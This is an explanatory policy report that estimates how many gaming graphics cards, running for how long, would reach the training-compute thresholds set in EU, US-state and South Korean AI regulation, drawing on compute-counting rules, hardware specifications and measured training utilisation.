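# How many gaming graphics cards would it take to reach a regulatory training-compute threshold?

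## What do training-compute thresholds count, and where are they set?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train an artificial intelligence model. Several governments have set thresholds for this total, above which a developer takes on duties such as notifying a regulator, assessing dangerous capabilities or publishing a safety plan. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower one of 10^23. California, New York and South Korea use 10^26. A treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would have thresholds starting at 10^22.

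Companies train the models these rules are meant to cover in data centres, on specialised processors. Gaming graphics cards do the same multiplications and additions, but no regulator records who owns them or what they run. Whether that matters for a given rule depends first on how many cards it would take to reach the threshold, and how long they would have to run. A threshold of 10^26 requires ten thousand times as much computation as one of 10^22, so it is important to be exact about what each threshold counts.

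### Operations, and operations per second

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. To train one, a developer splits a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of tokens through the model and measures the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters a little to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch. The first and longest stage of training is called pre-training. Shorter rounds of fine-tuning on selected examples and of reinforcement learning usually follow. In reinforcement learning, the computer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters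 to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, the computer's version of numbers with a decimal point. One such multiplication or addition is a FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, and a TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a total number of operations, which a large cluster reaches in weeks and a small one in years.

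Even lawyers confuse total operations with operations per second. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", and ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* puts the Korean threshold at 10^26 operations per second. Taken literally, the Korean figure would exempt everyone, because reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion NVIDIA H100s, a widely used data-centre chip with a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s in the European Commission's worked examples.

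Hardware is also measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is any set of chips whose combined peak speed matches one H100's. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card peaks at 165 TFLOP/s, which makes it about a sixth of an H100-equivalent.

### The lines and their legal status

| Training compute | Rule | What happens at the line | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | Oversight from the lower figure, a ban above the upper one | Proposal only |
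| More than 10^23 | EU, Commission guidelines | Model probably counts as "general-purpose" | In use, not binding |
| More than 10^25 | EU, AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of systemic risk | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| More than 10^26 | California, SB 53 | Model counts as a "frontier model" | In force |
| More than 10^26 | New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
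| 10^26 or more | South Korea, AI Basic Act | One of several joint conditions for safety duties | In force since 22 January 2026 on most accounts; fines mostly deferred |
| More than 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

The AI Act itself sets the European threshold of 10^25. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which left the number unchanged. A model above the threshold is presumed to have systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on its capabilities or impact. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

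The threshold may change, since Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a threshold review among the Commission's plans for the year, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had pressed for an update, that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

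The 10^23 FLOP threshold is less firm because it comes from the European Commission's guidelines on the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret with authority. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions both ways. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold does. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22. The current figure already reflects a decision to leave out small, non-commercial efforts. The Commission explains in a footnote that its earlier examples included several models below 10^23, all of which academic groups or research non-profits had trained for research only, and that it judged these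 unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, which New York adopted by amendment. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original act also considered how much a developer had spent on compute, and that the amended act considers revenue instead. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

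In both states, a developer's duties depend on its revenue. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework. One that passes 10^26 with less revenue need only provide a basic transparency report when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's penalty clause names only the large developers, but the act defines a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so a loose association of card owners would not escape the act just because it had not formed a company.

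Sources conflict on whether South Korea's final rules include a compute threshold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing, gives 22 January 2026 as the effective date of both the act and its enforcement decree. It lists three criteria for the safety duties: training compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. ZwillGen adds that a model must meet all three. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) traces the compute figure to the ministry's notice of the draft decree, which puts it at "at least" 10^26. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes a final decree without the draft's safety provisions. Four weeks earlier, Yoo (2025) had reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*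 that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted, and the ministry has since released safety guidelines for advanced AI. The 10^26 threshold is therefore probably in force, but only the text of the decree would settle the question. For now, the ministry is deferring most fines for at least a year.

Executive Order 14110 used the same 10^26 figure, and the same phrase about integer or floating-point operations, before the states did. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It also set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second, which applied to hardware rather than to any one model.

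The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues likewise limits both operations and machines. Owners would have to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 96 RTX 4090 cards by peak speed. At half its peak speed, a cluster of exactly 16 H100s would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold easily, but reaching the upper one would take years or many such clusters working together.

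### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers estimate training compute instead of counting every operation. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission describes two methods and accepts any other that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider that reports exactly 10^25 operations may therefore have performed anywhere from 0.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25.

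The hardware-based approach multiplies four things:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. U is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that makes about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the hardware is mixed, H becomes a weighted average. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. A pool of volunteers' cards needs both adjustments, because the cards differ and volunteers join and leave at will, but both are easy to calculate.

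The architecture-based approach ignores the machines and looks at the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers usually write this as 6ND, with N for the parameters. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate results that pass between layers. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the Commission gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

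The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token, and only while the compute spent relating tokens to one another across a long input stays small. The Commission's footnote on this last condition seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which any modern language model satisfies a thousand times over. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose paper the annex cites for the formula, apply the condition to the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The width is far smaller than the number of parameters, so the condition can fail for very long inputs, and 6PD then underestimates the compute.

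*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, names the same two approaches, calling the second "parameter-based", and discusses agreement between them as a way to verify what a developer declares. The check is useful because the estimates rely on very different inputs, with one using logs of chip use and the other using two facts about the model.

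### What goes into the total

For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it generally counts all compute that adds to the model's capabilities before release. This includes fine-tuning, as well as generating synthetic data (training text written by another model) that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

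The count excludes evaluations, safety tests, and failed experiments that only informed the researchers. It also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs in reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger parent model, the count excludes the parent's own training.

The Commission also excludes recomputed operations, which matters more for gaming cards than for data centres. A chip that is short of memory can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. This adds about two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, a third more work. The hardware formula will therefore give too high an estimate unless U also excludes the repeated operations.

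The Commission has providers count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision. Many chips run about twice as fast when they work with numbers half as long, so a developer who doubles the speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold in half the time. The laws in the two American states cover "integer or floating-point" operations, so training with whole numbers counts too. Article 51 of the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, which makes it less clear whether such training counts in Europe.

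When a developer makes a model by merging or averaging the parameters of other models, the Commission also counts the compute behind all of the combined parameters. This rule covers the most plausible way of using pooled gaming cards, though it was probably not written with them in mind. In low-communication training, several copies of a model train separately, each on its own hardware, and average their changes only occasionally. The compute used to train every copy counts toward the total.

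California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the total. Someone who modifies an openly released frontier model on a few cards at home is therefore still working with a frontier model, but does not become a frontier developer. To meet that definition, they must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold themselves.

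These thresholds count the operations performed in training, whatever the quality of the resulting model. The eight examples in the European Commission's annex show how loosely the two can be connected. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below 10^23 FLOP, while the smallest, with 600 million, is above it because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. Another was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and every pass counted in full.

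Erben and colleagues still defend compute as the best available proxy. They argue that it tracks capability on average, that developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it, and that it rises with cost, so regulation falls on the developers with the most resources. They concede that better algorithms keep making it possible to get more capability from fewer operations, and that the link between training compute and capability has weakened as developers shift effort from pre-training to synthetic data and to longer reasoning when the model is used. They advise using thresholds only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time.

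Training on gaming cards is likely to take many more operations than a data centre would need for an equally good model, because training over slow connections tends to waste some of the work. A group whose pooled cards perform 10^25 operations has crossed the European threshold even if a data centre could have matched its model with half as many. That smaller figure, the run's centralised-equivalent compute, is the one to use when estimating how capable the model might be.

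## How much training arithmetic does a gaming card do per second?

Whoever organises the training chooses two terms in the hardware formula, the number of chips and how long they run. The other two, peak speed and utilisation, depend on the equipment and software and are easy to get wrong for gaming cards. NVIDIA publishes more than a dozen peak speeds for each card, and the speed it advertises for the RTX 5090 is sixteen times the speed that applies to ordinary training. Since utilisation is a share of peak speed, a researcher who uses the wrong peak will also report a misleading utilisation.

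### Reading a specification sheet

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises "3352 AI TOPS", or 3,352 trillion operations per second, while its architecture paper for the same generation of cards gives 209.5 TFLOP/s for 16-bit training. The advertised figure is 16 times higher because it assumes sparsity (a factor of two), shorter numbers (a factor of four), and a faster way of adding up results (another factor of two).

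Sparsity is a shortcut that lets recent NVIDIA chips skip half of the multiplications when two out of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The advertised speed includes the skipped multiplications. Developers sometimes force a finished model into this pattern to reduce the computation needed to run it, but during ordinary training few parameters are exactly zero, so the shortcut doesn't help. Without it, the RTX 5090 peaks at 1,676 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's tables list this "dense" figure first and the sparse one after a slash.

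The 1,676 TFLOP/s figure is the peak for 4-bit numbers, which a chip can multiply quickly but which have only 15 possible values. The peak drops to 838 TFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 419 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the usual baseline for training. Among older cards, the RTX 4090 has no 4-bit floating-point format, and the RTX 3090 has none shorter than 16 bits.

The last factor of two comes from accumulation. Training is mostly matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is the sum of many products, often thousands. Tensor cores, the parts of the chip built for this, multiply small grids of numbers and add the products to running totals in a single step. The chip can hold those totals in 16 bits or 32, and 16 are often too few. In the standard 16-bit format, adding 1 to a total of 2,048 leaves it at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. A long sum can lose many small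 products this way. NVIDIA has therefore paired 16-bit inputs with 32-bit totals for training since its first tensor cores. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format that trades precision for a wider range, its tables list speeds only with 32-bit totals.

GeForce cards, NVIDIA's gaming line, run at half speed when they keep running totals in 32-bit precision. The RTX 3090 drops from 142 to 71 TFLOP/s, the RTX 4090 from 330 to 165, and the RTX 5090 from 419 to 209.5. NVIDIA's data-centre chips don't slow down in this way, which suggests that the company chose to limit the gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also mentions that NVIDIA has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. The report puts data-centre chips at about three times the speed of gaming cards for training large models in 2025.

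The remaining figure is easy to check. With 16-bit inputs and 32-bit totals, each tensor core on these cards does 128 operations per clock cycle. An RTX 4090 has 512 tensor cores and a rated clock speed of 2.52 billion cycles per second:

512 × 2.52 × 10^9 × 128 ≈ 165 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The same 128 operations per tensor core per cycle also give NVIDIA's figures for the 3090 and the 5090, so in this mode the newer cards are faster only because they have more tensor cores and, compared with the 3090, a higher clock speed. The RTX 3060, a cheaper card that is not in NVIDIA's tables, has 112 tensor cores and runs at about 1.78 billion cycles per second, which gives roughly 25 TFLOP/s.

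The table below gives peak rates for dense 16-bit arithmetic with totals kept in 32 bits. The gaming-card figures come from NVIDIA's architecture paper. The H100 figures come from *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), which presents training software for gaming cards and compares the cards with data-centre hardware.

| Chip | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Rated power (W) |
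|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | 40.6 | 8 | 448 | 220 |
| RTX 3090 | 71.2 | 24 | 936 | 350 |
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 24 | 1,008 | 450 |
| RTX 5070 | 61.7 | 12 | 672 | 250 |
| RTX 5080 | 112.6 | 16 | 960 | 360 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 32 | 1,792 | 575 |
| H100 | 989.4 | 80 | 3,300 | 700 |

One H100 has about the same peak speed as five RTX 5090s or fourteen RTX 3090s. It also does nearly four times as much arithmetic per watt as an RTX 4090 or 5090.

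A 4090 has more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, relative to its computing speed than an H100 does. At peak speed, it does about 164 operations for every byte it can read, against 300 for an H100. Gaming cards are weaker in the amount of memory and in the connections between cards. H100s in one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's dedicated connection, at 900 GB/s. The 4090 has no NVLink and relies on PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a computer, at 64 GB/s counting both directions.

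### What keeps gaming cards waiting

Training software has to store much more than the parameters, and even a medium-sized model doesn't fit in 24 GB. The usual remedy is offloading, which keeps most of the data in the computer's main memory and copies each layer to the card when it's needed. If a copy arrives late, the tensor cores sit idle.

The software can also save memory by recomputing intermediate results. Because the repeated operations don't count as training compute, a card that recomputes everything can't exceed about 75% utilisation at its rated clock speed, even if it never waits. Recomputing is still better than storing the results elsewhere. In tests on a 4090, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, found that recomputing a layer took between a sixth and a half of the time needed to fetch its results from main memory.

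When a machine has several cards, training speed also depends on the connections between them. A common method divides the parameters among the cards and has every card collect each layer's parameters from the others whenever it needs them. This works well over NVLink. On servers with gaming cards, these transfers can take up about 70% of the training time, according to an earlier study that Luo and colleagues cite. Recent gaming cards can't send data directly to each other over PCIe, so the data has to pass through the computer's main memory.

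Pipeline parallelism needs far less communication. Each card holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next card in the chain. The drawback is that the last card has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first card has to wait for the gradients to come back. In the simplest version, with S cards and a batch divided into M pieces, the idle share of the time is

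(S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

Eight cards are idle 47% of the time with eight pieces of work, and 10% of the time with 64. The formula assumes every card has the same amount of work. In practice, the step that turns the model's internal numbers into predictions over its whole vocabulary takes longer than an ordinary layer, and the other cards wait for it. Luo and colleagues found idle shares of up to 30% in existing schedules, even in ones more refined than the simple version.

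In their own system, RoundPipe, no layer has to belong to a particular card, because offloading keeps the parameters in main memory. RoundPipe gives each piece of work to the next card in turn. In simulations based on measured layer times, this reduced the idle share to below 4.5%. On a real server with eight 4090s, it trained models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the best earlier software. The experiments were fine-tuning, but they updated all the parameters of these models, which takes the same arithmetic per token as pre-training.

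### Measured utilisation

Schultheis and Alistarh give the most detailed measurements, for machines with one or four cards. Their software, LLMQ, combines offloading, selective recomputation and a custom way of moving data between cards. With 16-bit numbers, a single 4090 reached 71% utilisation on a model with 7 billion parameters and 59% on one with 14 billion. Using four 4090s raised utilisation on the larger model to 67%, because the cards could share the storage between them.

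These percentages are shares of the 165 TFLOP/s peak, as the token rate confirms. The 7-billion-parameter model takes about 43 billion operations per token, so 2,700 tokens per second works out to 116 TFLOP/s, or 70% of 165. The operation count is close to the six per parameter in the formula 6PD, so it leaves out recomputation.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEPipe*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 RTX 4090s. They used pipeline parallelism and divided each training text into slices so that the cards held fewer intermediate results at a time. They report 116 TFLOP/s, evidently per card, at 35% utilisation.

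That 35% and the base case's 35% are fractions of different peaks, so the first doesn't directly support the second. Sun and colleagues measured 116 TFLOP/s, which is 35% of 331 TFLOP/s, the 4090's peak with 16-bit totals. The same result is 70% of the base case's peak of 165 TFLOP/s. The base case assumes 35% of this lower peak, or 58 TFLOP/s per card, which is half of what they measured.

| Setup, 16-bit training | Model size (parameters) | Useful TFLOP/s per card | Share of 165 TFLOP/s |
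|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × RTX 4090, Schultheis and Alistarh | 7 billion | 117 | 71% |
| 1 × RTX 4090, same software | 14 billion | 97 | 59% |
| 4 × RTX 4090, same software | 14 billion | 111 | 67% |
| 4 × RTX 4090, same software | 32 billion | 107 | 65% |
| 4 × RTX 4090, LLaMA-Factory | 14 billion | 55 | about 33% |
| 64 × RTX 4090, Sun and colleagues | 13 billion | 116 | 70% |
| Base case | – | 58 | 35% |

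The 116 TFLOP/s figure may not have been typical of the 64-card run. Sun and colleagues call it "peak performance", and say that the cards took about as long per training step as 32 A100s, an older data-centre chip with a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s. To match 64 cards running at 116 TFLOP/s, each A100 would have needed to sustain 232 TFLOP/s, or 74% of its peak, which is very high for a cluster. Either the 32 A100s took somewhat longer per step than the 64 gaming cards, or 116 TFLOP/s was a best result.

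Luo and colleagues don't give a utilisation, but their results support the same conclusion. Their eight 4090s processed at least 76% as many tokens per second as existing software did on eight A800s, a version of the A100 with the same peak speed. Since a 4090 has only 53% of that peak when it uses 32-bit totals, its utilisation must have been over 1.4 times that of the A800s.

Software makes a large difference when several cards work together. Schultheis and Alistarh compared their own program with LLaMA-Factory, an existing training tool. On four 4090s, LLaMA-Factory trained the 14-billion-parameter model half as fast, at about 33% utilisation, and ran out of memory on the 32-billion-parameter model. On a single 4090, the two programs were almost equally fast with the 14-billion-parameter model, so much of the gap probably comes from communication between cards. When Schultheis and Alistarh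 replaced their custom transfers with NVIDIA's standard communication library, their program fell from 5,200 to 2,900 tokens per second, or about 37% utilisation. The same change made almost no difference on four L40S cards, which are professional cards that can exchange data directly.

For one machine with up to four 4090s, the evidence supports about 60 to 75% on 16-bit training with software written for gaming cards. With a general-purpose tool and models of 7 or 14 billion parameters, it supports about 55 to 65% on a single card but only about 33 to 45% on four. For many machines, the only evidence is the 64-card experiment, which suggests 70% at best. It also suggests perhaps 40 to 50% for the older scheduling methods, since MEPipe was 1.35 times as fast as them on average and 1.68 times at most.

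The base case is therefore cautious for cards in one room, possibly by a factor of two, but some caution is reasonable for a 180-day run. Luo and colleagues averaged their speeds over ten training steps after a warm-up, which leaves out crashes, restarts and failed cards. Heat could also slow the cards. The L40S cards managed only 37 to 44% in 16-bit training, apparently because they kept reaching their temperature or power limits. Nobody in these studies trained a model of more than 32 billion parameters from end to end, and larger models need longer chains of cards. Cards linked over the internet lose even more speed.

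### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

The utilisation figures above are all for 16-bit training, but the newer gaming cards have higher peak speeds on shorter numbers. When running totals are kept in 32 bits, the 4090 peaks at 330 TFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and the 5090 at 419, twice their 16-bit peaks. The 5090's 4-bit peak is 1,676 TFLOP/s, eight times its 16-bit peak.

The factor is eight instead of four because the penalty for 32-bit totals doesn't apply to 4-bit numbers on the 5090. The B200, a recent NVIDIA data-centre chip, has no such penalty, so going from 16 to 4 bits multiplies its peak by only four, to 9,000 TFLOP/s. One B200 is therefore worth almost eleven 5090s in 16-bit training but only about five in 4-bit training.

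Real gains are smaller than these peaks suggest. Schultheis and Alistarh measured speed-ups of around 50% from 8-bit training on 4090s, for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Their software does the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits and leaves the rest in 16, which by itself limits the possible gain to about 90%. Before converting numbers to 8 bits, it also has to find the largest value in each block of data and scale the block so that this value just fits into the 8-bit range, which takes time.

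A single 4090 processed 4,300 tokens per second on the 7-billion-parameter model, or about 185 TFLOP/s. This is over three times the 58 TFLOP/s of the base case, and it exceeds the card's 16-bit peak, so 16-bit training could not match it on the same card. Utilisation nevertheless fell from 71% to 61%, because Schultheis and Alistarh measure the 8-bit part of the work against the higher 8-bit peak.

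In Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens learned almost exactly as well in 8 bits as in 16, provided the format kept enough bits for precision. They also fine-tuned two larger models on school mathematics problems in 8 bits, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. But they warn that low precision often works in short runs and fails in long ones. Their longest pre-training run, on 30 billion tokens, took about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.3% of the lower European threshold.

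Rounding becomes a serious problem with 4-bit numbers, because the format can represent only zero and ±0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, adds a shared scale factor for every sixteen numbers, which lets each group cover a suitable range. Always rounding to the nearest value can bias the gradients slightly in one direction, and the errors add up over thousands of steps.

Earlier 4-bit methods avoided this by rounding at random. They rounded 2.25 to 2 three-quarters of the time and to 3 otherwise, so the average was correct. But random rounding adds noise. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) found that it more than doubled the mean squared error on test data, from 0.0090 to 0.0235. Their method mixes the numbers in each block with a random rotation, then rounds them to the nearest value. It corrects the remaining bias by adjusting the scale factors,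 which are the only values it rounds at random. This keeps the gradients correct on average with an error of 0.0094, close to that of ordinary rounding.

Models trained this way are still slightly worse than those trained in 16-bit. In tests on small language models, Panferov and colleagues reduced the gap in prediction error by at least 20% compared with earlier 4-bit methods, and by 15 to 25% in a second set of larger runs. The largest model had 1.9 billion parameters and was trained on 38 billion tokens, which takes about 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP, so these tests too were far below any threshold.

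On a 5090, the method makes the main matrix calculations more than four times as fast as in 16 bits. A complete training run for a model with about a billion parameters was only slightly over 1.8 times as fast, because much of the remaining work doesn't speed up. Larger models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication and might gain more, but they also bring back the delays from offloading and communication.

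Shorter numbers don't reduce the operations that count toward a threshold, but they do reduce the number of cards needed to perform them. The hardware formula, solved for the number of chips, shows by how much:

N = C / (L × H × U)

If the peak speed H doubles and the utilisation U stays the same, a developer needs half as many cards to reach the same threshold in the same time. At the speed-ups measured so far, 8-bit training on 4090s would need about two-thirds as many cards as 16-bit training, and 4-bit training on 5090s about 55% as many. Training on extra tokens to make up for the quality lost at lower precision would offset part of this reduction, and the extra operations would also count toward the threshold.

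## How many cards are needed, for how many months, and at what cost?

The number of cards needed is the threshold divided by the useful computation one card does during the run. The base case is an RTX 4090 with a peak speed of 165 TFLOP/s, running day and night for 180 days at 35% utilisation. The calculation for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is as follows.

Useful speed of one card: 165 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 5.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s

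Total work: 10^25 / (5.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^11 card-seconds, or 48 million card-hours

Length of the run: 180 × 24 = 4,320 hours

Cards: 48 million / 4,320 ≈ 11,100

The other thresholds follow by moving the decimal point.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Card-hours | RTX 4090s for 180 days | Time for one card alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 48,000 | 11 | 5.5 years |
| 10^23 | 480,000 | 110 | 55 years |
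| 10^24 | 4.8 million | 1,100 | 550 years |
| 10^25 | 48 million | 11,100 | 5,500 years |
| 10^26 | 480 million | 111,000 | 55,000 years |

This count assumes that every card works for all 4,320 hours, no card fails, the model fits into the available memory, and 11,100 cards work together as efficiently as a handful in one room. The count is therefore a lower bound for cards spread across thousands of homes.

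Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates, by rough extrapolation, that training across 10,000 separate nodes would take about six times as many operations as centralised training for the same performance. On that estimate, the group would need around 67,000 cards to match the quality of a centralised 10^25-operation run, rather than the 11,100 needed just to reach 10^25 operations.

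### How much the count depends on its inputs

The table below gives the number of RTX 4090s needed for 10^25 FLOP at different utilisations and run lengths.

| Utilisation | 90 days | 180 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77,900 | 39,000 | 19,200 |
| 35% | 22,300 | 11,100 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 15,600 | 7,800 | 3,800 |

The next one keeps the base case's 180 days and 35% utilisation, and changes the card or its working hours.

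| Change to the base case | Cards for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| RTX 4090, eight hours a day | 33,400 |
| RTX 3060 | 72,000 |
| RTX 3070 | 45,200 |
| RTX 3090 | 25,800 |
| RTX 5080 | 16,300 |
| RTX 5090 | 8,800 |

Within plausible ranges, the choice of card affects the number needed most, since an RTX 5090 does about eight times as much arithmetic per second as an RTX 3060. Raising utilisation from 10% to 50% cuts the number by a factor of five, extending the run from 90 days to a year cuts it by a factor of four, and running the cards 24 hours a day instead of eight cuts it by a factor of three.

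An organiser can find out which cards the members own, though, and can decide how long to train. Utilisation is harder to predict, because the measurements on single machines and one 64-card cluster are a poor guide to thousands of cards on home connections. For a given set of cards, utilisation is the largest source of doubt.

Reaching 10^25 FLOP could take about 3,000 RTX 5090s running for a year at 50% utilisation, or 1.5 million RTX 3060s running eight hours a day for 90 days at 10% utilisation. The choice of threshold can matter more than all these inputs combined. Reaching 10^23 FLOP would take about 15,000 cards under the most pessimistic assumptions, while reaching 10^26 would take about 30,000 under the most optimistic.

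Schultheis and Alistarh measured 185 TFLOP/s in 8-bit training on a single RTX 4090. At that speed, about 3,500 cards would reach 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, but nobody has shown the same speed across thousands of cards.

### Why a run cannot usefully last for years

A group willing to train for longer would need far fewer cards. About 550 RTX 4090s would perform 10^25 operations in ten years, and the AI Act sets no time limit for reaching that total. But the model would be badly out of date by then, because others would have started later with better hardware and training methods.

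Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline T. The developer buys hardware and starts training at time S. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total compute by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor is the speed of the hardware and the second is the time left to use it. Waiting one more day increases the first by a fraction g of a day's worth and reduces the second by a fraction 1/(T − S). The best starting date is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal, so the best run length is

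T − S = 1/g

Better algorithms have the same effect as faster hardware, because they let the developer get more out of each operation. So does a growing budget, if the developer has to buy everything at the start. With all three, the formula becomes

Longest useful run = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)

Each g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a quantity that doubles every year has a rate of 0.69. Sevilla and colleagues used rates of 0.28 for hardware, 0.54 for software and 1.03 for spending. Hardware progress alone gives a limit of 3.6 years. Adding software reduces it to 1.2 years, and adding spending as well reduces it to 6.5 months.

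Epoch AI later updated the inputs, estimating that algorithms improve by a factor of three each year and the computing speed a dollar buys by a factor of 1.35. As continuous yearly rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30, which give a limit of 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch left out spending because developers can now add newly bought chips during a run, so they don't have to wait for a larger budget before they start. If spending is included and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, the limit falls to about 5.3 months. The base case of 180 days, or 5.9 months, lies between the two results.

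A run somewhat shorter or longer than the best length loses little. Suppose a developer has a year until the deadline and can either start immediately or wait six months and then train for six. At Epoch's rates of hardware and software progress, waiting halves the training time but doubles what each hour of training achieves, since √(3 × 1.35) is about 2. Both plans therefore achieve about 94% of what the best length would. A 90-day run achieves 66%, a two-year run 46%, and a five-year run less than 2%.

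Unlike the developer in this model, the organiser of a pool of gaming cards gains little by waiting for better hardware, because members already own their cards and new members can join with newer ones during the run. The training method is harder to replace midway. Counting only Epoch's estimate for algorithmic progress, the limit on the run's length would be about 11 months.

The formula also assumes that developers are trying to get the most from their compute by a certain date, but they may have other priorities. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the model against actual training runs. According to a reply to that paper, developers do mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but a limit of roughly a year should still hold while hardware and algorithms improve at their recent pace.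 Frontier developers have been getting closer to that limit, as the length of their runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

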